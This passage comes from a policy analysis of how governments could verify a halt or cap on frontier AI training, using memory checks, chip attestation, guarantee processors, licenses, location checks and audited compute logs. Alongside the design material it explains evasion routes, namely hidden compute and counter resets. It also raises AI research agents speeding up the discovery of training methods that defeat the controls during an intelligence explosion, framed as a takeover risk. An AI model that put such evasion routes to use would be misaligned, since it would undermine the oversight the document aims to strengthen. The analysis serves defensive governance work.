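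Memory contents can help a verifier detect training, because training has to store a gradient and running averages as well as the weights, while a server that answers customers stores only the weights and the caches of open conversations. If approved models and their caches fill the memory, there is no room for a large training run. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists "memory pinging", in which the verifier asks for the contents of random memory locations, as an optional addition to its network taps.

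However, small errors in accounting for memory can leave enough room for training. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has about 19 terabytes of accelerator memory. If 5% of that is unaccounted for, almost a terabyte is free, which is enough to train a model with several billion weights.

Idle time is a more ordinary problem. Customers send fewer requests at night, and the developer needs spare machines for sudden surges. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative split, 7% of compute is idle, which is more than 5%. The developer could switch off spare racks, or the verifier could give them a pointless calculation whose answer is easy to check. Switching racks off would slow the response to a surge, and running the calculation would use extra electricity.

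### Three thresholds

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a target for each of the stricter measures. Its author expected that any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms, and that training would hardly slow without at least one.

| Measure | Threshold | Reason for the threshold | Author's original view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | More than 95% of computation accounted for | The developer may have 5% of its compute hidden elsewhere anyway | Probably practical, but no robust version existed |
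| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | Loading even a small 3-gigabyte model takes eight hours under the tight cap | Maybe impractical |
| Recomputation | Covert channels below 0.01% of traffic | A rack could leak only about 10 bytes a second | Probably practical, but reaching even 1% was uncertain |

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these targets and at first left open whether governments could meet them on short notice. In a later edit, after further thought and conversations, the author considered it feasible to develop the measures quickly, said proof of memory and recomputation would probably work, and expected prototypes of some of the measures within a few months.

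Amodo Design's measurements are consistent with that ranking, since its wipes would have to be roughly ten times faster to finish within a few minutes. Recomputation looks more promising because Cankaya obtained exact matches on ordinary serving software. But the 0.01% has to cover every covert channel, including some that exact matching doesn't close, such as packet timing.

The 95% target also depends on how much compute is hidden elsewhere, and makes sense if that share is about 5%. If a government had reduced the hidden share to 0.1%, an unexplained 5% of the monitored fleet would be about 50 times larger than all the compute outside it, and the developer's best hiding place would be its own declared data centers.

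### Whether to begin with inference only

The case for Plan A's order is largely about time, since AI Futures Project is unsure how much remains and wants something like its plan in place soon. Inspectors can fit caps and taps to existing data centers and confirm that no large training run is possible, without having to judge which runs are acceptable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the devices that hardware specialists should build and test now. David (in Somerville) adds the political argument that a treaty costs less and is more likely to happen if the tools for it are nearly ready.

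Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. She describes an alternative, training verification, which checks that permitted training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations, though she accepts that this is arguably harder. She is concerned about the balance between the two because she sees growing interest in putting inference first. Amodo, for example, includes "inference and not training" among the claims it wants verification to prove. Lui doesn't call inference-only verification useless or ask everyone to switch to training verification.

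Her warning seems right for a halt that exempts safety researchers' training or customers' fine-tuning. A government that relied on inference-only tools would have to forbid that work or move it to accelerators the tools can't check. Pressure to allow such training would grow as the halt went on, and the verifier would then need methods that nobody had finished developing. Starting with inference still makes sense for an emergency pause of a few months. Inference and training verification also share some equipment, including the taps and the recomputation servers, so early work on one could help the other.

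### Research agents and new algorithms

An inference-only regime would still allow research agents to run. Their plans and code are text, which is small enough to send even under the tightest bandwidth cap. A 60-kilobyte research paper would leave a rack in less than a second. Removing the backend cables wouldn't affect the agents much, and memory wipes would interrupt them no more than they interrupt customers' agents. The agents' computation could also count as declared inference under proof of work, so a fleet full of research agents could pass the 95% test.

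Those agents could look for training methods that communicate less, which would undermine the whole approach. Caps and wipes slow training only because current methods communicate so much, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* finds no fundamental reason why they must. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around the strict measures, if such algorithms exist, and hopes that governments would use that time to build sturdier protections into chips. The estimate assumes that AI isn't doing rapid research. During an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement, the author thinks the measures might still slow training, but that this isn't guaranteed.

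One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related objection, that Plan A does nothing to slow the search for fundamentally more efficient learning algorithms, which could make restrictions on giant data centers insufficient. A reply called this overstated and pointed to measures in the plan meant to slow algorithmic progress. Such measures would have to cover what the research agents are asked to do, because the physical limits affect only the training runs that test the agents' ideas.

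## Chips that report, meter or lock their own use

A verifier can fit probes, taps and bandwidth caps around an accelerator, and the accelerator can also produce evidence itself. Nvidia's recent chips can already sign a report about their identity and software. Researchers have proposed chips that would also count their operations, stop at a set limit, or shut down when a license runs out, but these are still designs.

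### How a chip signs a report

Engineers call the signing process attestation. It depends on a private key, a secret number stored in each chip and used to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. A report takes four steps:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. These fingerprints, called measurements, go into protected storage.
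2. The verifier asks for a report and sends a fresh random number, so that the operator can't replay an old one.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts attestation with secure boot, in which a device starts only if its software carries the manufacturer's signature. The device needs only a public key for secure boot, so it has no secret to protect, but attestation relies on a private key, and anyone who extracts that key from a chip can forge the chip's reports.

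Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free service for monitoring data centers, already includes attestation. In the last step, Nvidia's own servers compare the measurements with reference values created along with each version of the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) and return a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support attestation, so the service can monitor an older H100 but can't attest it.

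A government might not want to depend on Nvidia's verdict. Nvidia also supports offline checks that use a table of the chips' public keys, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). A regulator could use such a table to check the reports on its own computers.

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, and it extends attestation so that the signed report covers that program as well as the firmware. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using this to record how developers trained their models. In EQTY's approach, keys in the hardware sign a record of the software first loaded, and another key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

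### What the report leaves out

| What the verifier wants to know | What attestation shows |
|---|---|
| Whether the chip is genuine and its firmware approved | Both, at the time of the report |
| Which program is running | The program's fingerprint, if confidential computing is on |
| Whether the program is training a model | Only what the verifier can work out from the program's code |
| How much the chip has computed | Nothing, unless an approved program keeps count |
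| Who requested the job, and why | Nothing |
| Whether the developer has other chips | Nothing |

A program's fingerprint reveals more when the program has fewer uses. General-purpose AI software such as PyTorch can either train a model or run one for customers, so its fingerprint doesn't show which it is doing. A verifier would learn more if the developer used serving software that could only run approved models with fixed weights. But the developer would then need a new approval for every software update, perhaps several times a month.

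Even then, a chip running a customer's coding agent and a chip running the developer's research agent would send identical reports if both agents used the same approved model.

The last row of the table matters because the developer chooses which chips to enroll. Petrie and Aarne point out that confidential computing makes records harder to fake but doesn't stop anyone from running other software outside it. If a developer enrolled 80,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, all 80,000 could pass their checks every day while the other 20,000 ran experiments. The verifier would need an independent count of the chips and have to treat a missing report as seriously as a failed one.

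The main commercial use of confidential computing is to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. Under a halt, that company is the one under suspicion, and it controls the building, the spare parts and the repair staff. Researchers have published physical attacks on these protections, so a chip's report is weaker evidence when the company owns the chip and can work on it undisturbed.

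Nvidia's H100 has passed FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for cryptographic hardware, at Level 2 of 4, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices were rated Level 4, all made by IBM or Private Machines, and none was an AI accelerator. They still think attested software may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. That seems reasonable for a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, where tampering with a large share would take many technicians, but less so for a few hundred chips in a locked room.

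### From one chip to a whole data center

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from single chips to entire sites. Processors, accelerators and network chips can already attest to their own state, but the existing tools are fragmented. Aarne would combine them into one system and add tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders could access, and verifiable controls on who enters the building.

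The cameras would make the chips' reports more believable. If the footage shows that nobody has opened a rack since the last inspection, the verifier has less reason to suspect someone has altered the chips inside. The footage could also show whether anyone brought in extra accelerators. An operator could then prove which code was running, or describe a model's general architecture, without handing over the weights.

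Engineers still have to develop some of the protocols and the physical security, and nobody has written standards precise enough for a law or an agreement to refer to. Ruiloba Portilla, whom Aarne mentored, reviewed existing security standards as groundwork for a set of minimum requirements. A government halting research at a domestic company could manage without a complete standard for a while, since it could seal the racks and post inspectors on site. A standard would matter more if the government had to monitor dozens of sites for years.

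### A second processor to watch the first

Attestation describes the software on a chip but doesn't control what the chip does. Petrie and Aarne's report sets out a design that would do both, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). It has two main parts.

The guarantee processor is a small computer attached to the accelerator. It collects data about the accelerator's work, checks it against a set of rules, and signs a certificate if the work complies. The certificate can leave the building without the data. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than an accelerator, its designers could publish the design for outsiders to examine.

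The secure enclosure is a shell that protects both chips from tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one has sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires in its walls, and permanently disables the accelerator if anyone breaks in. Heat complicates the design, because a modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts and air or coolant has to pass through the shell. Petrie and Aarne think that state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say how much it would cost per chip.

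For a domestic halt, tamper-evident enclosures may be enough. If a company openly breaks the seals, the government can cut power to the site and prosecute. Chips that destroy themselves make more sense for a treaty, because a state that openly breaks the seals has no authority above it.

In the most secure version, the guarantee processor works through an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. The verifier then doesn't have to rely on the accelerator to report its own traffic. The interlock could be part of a new chip or replace the network card that connects a server to the backend network. The replacement card would be easier to add to existing machines but would miss traffic between chips that are wired together inside a rack.

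An interlock can also restrict which accelerators work together. Before a job starts, the developer declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority and receives the encryption keys of the approved partners. Data sent to any other accelerator would be unreadable. A regulator could, for example, approve groups of at most eight servers, which would limit training much as removing the backend cables would, but without anyone touching the wiring. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of its computing power, and that encrypting the faster links between neighboring chips would take about 3%.

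The guarantee processor could also be used to identify the kind of job running. The developer could declare every operation, and the guarantee processor would repeat a random portion to check the answers. Alternatively, the accelerator could be available only through software with a limited set of functions that excludes those needed for training. The set would have to be very restrictive because training and inference both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and a developer who could combine multiplications freely might be able to rebuild the missing functions.

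### Counting operations

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations used to produce any result. Each interlock counts the operations its own accelerator has performed since it was last switched on. A large job uses many accelerators, so the interlocks also have to combine their counts.

Adding up totals would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs another 1,000 and reports a total of 3,000 when it sends its result back. If A adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

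The design avoids this by having each interlock keep a list with an entry for every accelerator whose work has contributed to its data. The interlock sends this list with any data it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own list and keeps the higher number for any accelerator that appears in both. In the example, A ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators normally exchange.

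To enforce a cap, the interlock adds up the list and stops the job when the sum reaches the limit. A developer might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model outside the system and reloading it as if it were new data. To prevent this, the interlocks would record a fingerprint of all incoming data, and the rules could require an auditor's approval or a long delay for large inputs. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay per restart, reaching 10²⁷ would take about 30 months.

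This is a sensible way to limit large training runs, but it works poorly against small experiments. Testing a training method on a model with 100 million weights, as in the earlier example, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. MIRI's draft agreement begins to require approval at 10²² operations, roughly 8,000 times as many. On the drafters' assumptions about efficiency, one H100 could finish the test in about 20 minutes.

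A regulator could set a much lower cap. But the counter doesn't distinguish one experiment from thousands of short conversations, so a busy chip serving customers would reach the cap in the same 20 minutes. The chip would then have to restart with an empty memory, which would disrupt customers just as a memory wipe would.

The count may also miss some of the computation used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. An interlock passes on its count only when it sends data, so the totals elsewhere may leave out computation used for attempts that the developer discards. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning.

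### One license, from issue to expiry

A license would give the regulator more direct control than a limit on job size. The accelerator would run only until a certain date, or until it had performed a certain number of operations. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might be able to enforce such a license on existing accelerators. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include offline licensing among their tools for a "Compute Pause Button", along with caps on operations and remote shutdown of large clusters. They acknowledge that the tools requiring changes to hardware are not yet ready to deploy.

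Suppose a research accelerator runs on 30-day licenses, and the government orders a halt on March 12.

1. On March 1, the developer requests a new license for the chip and supplies evidence of how it used the chip in February. The regulator approves the request and returns a signed file with the chip's identity number and an expiry date of March 31.
2. The firmware checks the signature and confirms that the file is for this chip. The accelerator carries on working.
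3. On March 12, the regulator stops issuing licenses for research accelerators. The chip keeps running, because its license is still valid.
4. On March 31, the license expires and the firmware stops accepting jobs.
5. When the halt ends, the developer loads a new license and the chip works again.

If the license expires on a set date, the chip needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, or the license will never expire. A license that expires after a set number of operations avoids that problem, but a chip that is often idle could keep running long after the order to halt.

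The 19-day delay in the example matters because research could continue throughout it. If the regulator issues licenses evenly over time, a research accelerator has half a license period left on average, so

computing still available after the order ≈ research accelerators × license period ÷ 2.

In Larsen and Dean's example split, 64% of accelerators work on capability research. For a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 30-day licenses would then leave 960,000 accelerator-days, enough for about 80 times the MIRI drafters' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on the drafters' assumptions. One-day licenses would leave 32,000 accelerator-days, enough for nearly three times the limit.

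Shorter licenses make the fleet more vulnerable to failures at the regulator. If every chip needed a new license each day, a day-long failure could stop the chips serving customers as well as those used for research. With 30-day licenses, the same failure would affect only the chips due for renewal that day, about 3% of the fleet, and early renewal could protect even those. The regulator could give research chips one-day licenses and customer-serving chips 30-day ones, but the developer might then move research onto the chips with longer licenses.

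A license allows a chip to run but does not specify for what purpose, so the regulator needs other evidence before renewing it. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on proof that the chip has followed the rules. The proof could be an attestation that the chip ran only approved serving software, or a certificate from a guarantee processor.

### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks are the closest of these mechanisms to wide use, mainly because the United States wants to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips into China. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about one in 200 of the frontier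 AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Martin also reports that Nvidia will keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they should be. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say which chips the requirement covers, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The tool estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. A Reuters report, carried as The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, quotes an Nvidia official as comparing its precision to that of other internet-based services. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the general method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a signed message that proves its identity. No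 signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away. It can't be in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 27 milliseconds. An operator can only delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would need something close to the server that could sign with the chip's key.

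Real signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and rarely follow a straight line, which makes the location estimates less precise. Using more servers improves precision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes systems with a dozen or more servers and gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, enough to identify the right country nearly every time. Voltgrid News cites a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles, a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

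Verifying a halt at an American developer is a different problem from detecting smuggling. Location checks could reveal that the developer had sent registered accelerators abroad or to a distant site, but they couldn't distinguish two data centers in the same city or show who is using a chip remotely. They would miss a halted developer that rented accelerators from a cloud company in its usual region, because every chip would still be where it was supposed to be.

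### The bills before Congress

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes an early version that would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days of becoming law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. It would also let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of checking for smuggling, including inspections at the customer's site, statements from companies, and signals from the chips.

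Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the act calls for "periodic" inspections, which could let a company prepare for each visit. For the same reason, inspectors verifying a halt would need to arrive with little or no warning.

The industry has given mixed signals about whether the tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track the chips, although they never put this in writing. His account is in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Two weeks later, Nvidia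 decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend.

As of early December 2026, the bill was not law, but senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

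Passing the Chip Security Act would do little to help verify a domestic halt. The committee's text applies to chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so it would not cover a developer's American data centers. Its requirements are meant to detect diverted chips and would not show what a chip computes. The main benefit for a halt would be indirect, as manufacturers would gain experience with signed reports across many sites.

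### The argument over off-switches

Nvidia opposes any mechanism that would let someone else turn off a customer's chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such controls create a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compares buying a chip with a kill switch to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also notes that its GPUs run in medical scanners, self-driving cars and air-traffic systems.

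Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could have obtained the keys and read the messages. Researchers found basic flaws in the system, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of a government backdoor undermined people's trust.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it doesn't require any of this. The Center for AI Safety points to a clause stating that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch, or a geofence that disables a chip outside an approved area. It also argues that location checks are not a backdoor, since a backdoor is hidden access to a system. Nvidia itself distinguished monitoring from control when it announced its monitoring software in December 2025, saying that the software was optional and could read data from a GPU but couldn't change how the GPU worked.

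That reply is convincing for location checks but not for licenses or caps, which are meant to stop a chip from working. To address part of Nvidia's concern, FlexHEG's designers would publish the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders could look for backdoors, and would require several parties to approve any change to the rules. In a domestic system, for example, a new restriction might need signatures from both a regulator and a court, so a hacker who stole one signing key couldn't shut down the fleet with a false order.

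A hacker could attack the licensing service and stop it from issuing renewals, and requiring more signatures would give the hacker more targets. Longer licenses would give the regulator time to recover but would slow a halt. The government could also expose fewer people to this risk by requiring licenses only for large AI clusters, and not for hospital scanners or cars, though the clusters' customers would still be exposed.

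Nvidia's objection matters because chips with secure boot accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A regulator can't install a license system on Nvidia's accelerators unless Nvidia helps, either voluntarily or under a legal order. The regulator would need similar cooperation from Google if a developer also used Google's TPUs.

### Firmware, retrofits and new chips

A government could order a halt within days if it thought a developer was close to a dangerous result, but most of the technology described here would take much longer to put in place.

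| Change | Who has to act | Evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Use attestation that chips already support | The operator installs software | Nvidia's service reached 100,000 GPUs within about a year of its public announcement |
| Add location checks or licenses in firmware | The manufacturer writes and signs the firmware | No firm estimate for licenses; location checks may need little work |
| Fit guarantee processors to existing machines | Outside engineers build them and operators install them | Designers set a goal of 2027, in April 2025 |
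| Build guarantees into new chips | The manufacturer redesigns the chip and customers replace old ones | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

Updating firmware is the quickest way to change a chip's behavior because it needs no new parts. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, says he doesn't think location checks would be much work for Nvidia. A license system would probably take longer because a mistake could stop thousands of customers' machines. Its designers would also have to assume the chip's owner wanted to break it.

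Retrofits avoid the wait for a new generation of chips. A guarantee processor might plug into a spare drive slot, or replace a server's network card or management module. But the largest data center operators have built their own network hardware and software around the existing cards, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing those cards would be possible but costly.

The estimate for new chips combines two delays. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the features to all leading designs would take one to four years. Using data from Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the new chips would replace the older ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034.

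In an emergency, a government would therefore have to rely mostly on features that accelerators already have. It could order the developer to turn on attestation on chips that support it, switch off chips that don't, and put seals and cameras on the racks. A license system would give the government another option, provided that the manufacturer had tested the firmware and the developer had installed it before the order.

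Waiting for new chips would take even longer if the halt covered small experiments. The Epoch AI data indicate when old accelerators stop being useful for training the largest models. An H100 that is too slow for that work can still run small experiments, and it will never need a license unless someone changes its firmware.

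## Audited logs of how a developer uses its compute

A signed report from a chip can show what software the chip runs, but not who requested the job or what the result was for. The developer usually has that information, because it needs to know which team is using its accelerators and which customer to bill. A verifier could start from the developer's records and test whether they are accurate.

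The AI Futures Project published a detailed plan for auditing compute use in November 2026. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses, and outside auditors would check the reports, which the group calls verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland argued for these disclosures, and a week later Larsen and Dean proposed logging every job, classifying the jobs, publishing the totals, and having an auditor verify them. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

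### What the developer writes down

Each log entry gives the type of accelerator, the time the job ran and the number of accelerator-hours it used. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it involved | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it, if any |
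| Serving customers | Customer's API key or login | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Internal API key | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens and usually the transcript | The jobs it monitors |

An API key is a code that software sends with a request to identify its account. The auditor can use it to tell a customer's coding agent from the developer's research agent, even if both run the same model, as long as the developer's records of who holds each key are accurate.

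The links let an auditor trace work that agents hand to one another. If a research agent writes a training script and launches it, the log entries for the agent and the training job link to each other. An auditor who finds an unexplained experiment can follow the links to the key behind it.

Some transcripts will be missing because certain customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no copy of their text. The log would still show the account, the model and the number of tokens, but an auditor couldn't read what the customer asked for. A developer could hide research by running it through such an account, so the auditor would want to confirm that the customer exists, is independent of the developer and pays its bills.

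### From one job to a published total

One of Larsen and Dean's sample log entries is a research job belonging to an employee called "mchen". The job runs a training script on a dataset named "web-mix-v9" and uses 96,000 accelerator-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. If it lasted two weeks (336 hours), it would occupy about 286 chips continuously.

The developer first converts these hours to a common unit, since its fleet probably contains several kinds of chip. Larsen and Dean suggest H100-equivalents. If one GB200 chip counts as 2.5 H100s, a ratio chosen here for illustration, the job used

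96,000 × 2.5 = 240,000 H100-equivalent hours.

The published shares depend on the ratio used to convert newer chips into H100s. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 H100s for research and 50,000 newer chips for customers. Research takes 33% of its compute if a newer chip counts as two H100s, but only 29% if it counts as 2.5. Both ratios are defensible, because a newer chip may be much faster at arithmetic but only somewhat faster at reading memory. The disclosure would include the ratios so readers can notice if the developer changes them between reports.

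Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Larsen and Dean define capability work as anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes experimenting with algorithms and data, generating data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. The sample job looks like capability research. An evaluation or an internal coding agent could count as either, depending on the project it serves.

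The developer also estimates how much compute was idle. This covers spare machines kept to replace broken ones, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use.

Finally, it adds up the hours in each category. A fleet equal to 100,000 H100s provides 33.6 million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks, so the sample job accounts for 0.7% of the total. If the capability jobs come to 21.5 million hours, the published figure is 64%.

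Larsen and Dean imagine a disclosure every two weeks that would include the compute allocation, the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capability work, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

These descriptions give outsiders a way to test the classification. If projects using 10% of the supposedly non-capability compute were really capability research, the chance that a sample of 30 would include at least one of them is

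1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

At 1%, the chance is 26% for one report and 84% over six. Choosing projects in proportion to compute also keeps a developer from hiding one very large job among many small ones. But the developer writes the descriptions, so the auditor has to compare them with the code and the results.

A government wouldn't need the company to publish any of this in order to enforce a halt. Lifland considers public disclosure less essential than the verified records. Disclosure would mainly help competitors and the public trust a company that claimed to be slowing down.

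### The same fleet before and after

Larsen and Dean illustrate a large cut in capability research with two allocations.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some customer traffic, about 2% of compute in the first allocation, also feeds back into training. Counting this traffic as capability work raises that work's share of compute to 66% before the cut and 20% after. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, the cut would move about 45,000 from capability research to other uses. Customer service, classifiers and other research each grow about 2.7-fold, so the freed compute is divided in proportion to what each already had.

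Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to adopt a more durable policy.

Under a ban on capability research, the top line of the table would have to read 0%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a simpler rule for a temporary pause, under which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Auditors would need to separate customers' use from all other use, but wouldn't have to judge whether a research project was about safety. The rule would also stop safety research on the company's accelerators.

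The same proposal includes a milder rule that reserves at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research. The company must publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. This gives it less reason to use the safety share for capability research, because its competitors would benefit too.

Even under the strict version, an outside firm could help the developer's research by using the public service to generate training data and selling it to the developer. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers. Auditors would need to check purchases as well as the log, since a developer could buy data during a halt and use it afterward. The group also warns that companies might generate data in advance and that people would keep finding ways to make inference more efficient.

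The log could support rules about which models do the research. Another option in the August proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. An auditor could check when the model named in each internal entry finished training. Lifland points out that enforcing this rule also requires checking that the company doesn't bring in research done by its own publicly available models or use another company's models.

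### Matching the log to the machines

As Lifland notes, an auditor has to check the compute it can see and also look for compute it can't.

For visible work, the auditor can pick entries from the log, ask to see the code, the data and the output, and recompute some of the answers. For hidden work, the auditor needs an independent figure for how much compute was available. The basic calculation is

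unexplained time = (accelerators owned or rented × hours) − logged time − idle time.

Suppose the developer has 100,000 identical accelerators, which provide 33.6 million accelerator-hours in two weeks. If the log records 30.9 million hours of work and the developer reports 2.35 million as idle, 350,000 hours are unexplained. That is about 1% of the total, equivalent to about 1,000 accelerators running for the entire period. Crashed jobs and mismatched clocks could account for some of the gap, so it doesn't prove a violation, but the auditor can ask the developer to explain it site by site.

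Several other records can help to fill in this calculation.

| Record | Where it comes from | What the auditor can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Sellers' invoices and site inspections | Total compute available | Accelerators at unknown sites |
| Site power | Electricity meters | Whether idle machines were really idle | Research that takes the place of customer work |
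| Cloud bills | Cloud providers | Whether the log includes rented accelerators | Accelerators that another company rents |
| Scheduler records | Software that assigns jobs to accelerators | Whether each job has a log entry | Jobs that bypass the scheduler |

The idle figure needs care because a developer could report busy accelerators as idle. If it lists 7,000 of its 100,000 accelerators as idle, the site should draw about 123 megawatts, assuming as before that an accelerator and its server draw 1.3 kilowatts when running and a quarter of that when idle. If all 7,000 were secretly working, the site would draw 130 megawatts. That is just over 5% more, about the same as the unexplained variation assumed earlier for a site serving customers. An auditor relying on a site meter might barely detect 7,000 busy machines and would probably miss 3,000.

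Metering each rack would make the check much more sensitive, since a busy rack draws about four times as much power as an idle one. The developer could also move its spare machines into a few racks and switch most of those machines off. If manufacturers built meters into their chips, these could provide another count of busy time.

Cloud bills are useful because the ​provider has a commercial reason to count the hours accurately. The auditor should get them directly from the provider. Some providers also invest in the developers whose use they would be reporting, so their records may need spot checks too.

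### Work that nobody logged

An auditor who checks every entry in a log can still miss an experiment that an employee started outside the logging software, because the entries that were recorded may all be accurate. Checking the log against scheduler records helps only partly, since the same administrators may control both systems.

Financial auditors face a similar problem with unrecorded debts and sales. They check that a transaction in the account books happened by looking for its invoice. To look for missing transactions, they start with invoices or deliveries and check that each one is in the books.

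An auditor of compute could work in both directions too, from the log to the hardware and from the hardware to the log. In the first, it would choose a log entry and ask for evidence that the job ran as described. In the second, it would choose an accelerator and a time, establish from power readings or an inspection that the accelerator was busy, and then look for the matching entry. As with recomputation, if unlogged jobs occupied 1% of the fleet's time, 300 checks of this second kind would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer must not be able to predict the auditor's choices, and the auditor needs a reliable way to tell a busy accelerator from an idle one.

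An hourly commitment to the log would stop the developer from writing the missing entry after learning which accelerator the auditor chose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further, requiring tamper-resistant evidence about each job and separate measures against hidden jobs.

All this still depends on a complete inventory of accelerators, which has to come from sales records and physical searches.

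### The 6% estimate

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that volunteers to publish its compute allocation has limited reason to cheat, but a company under a cap or a halt can gain a research advantage from every accelerator-hour it hides.

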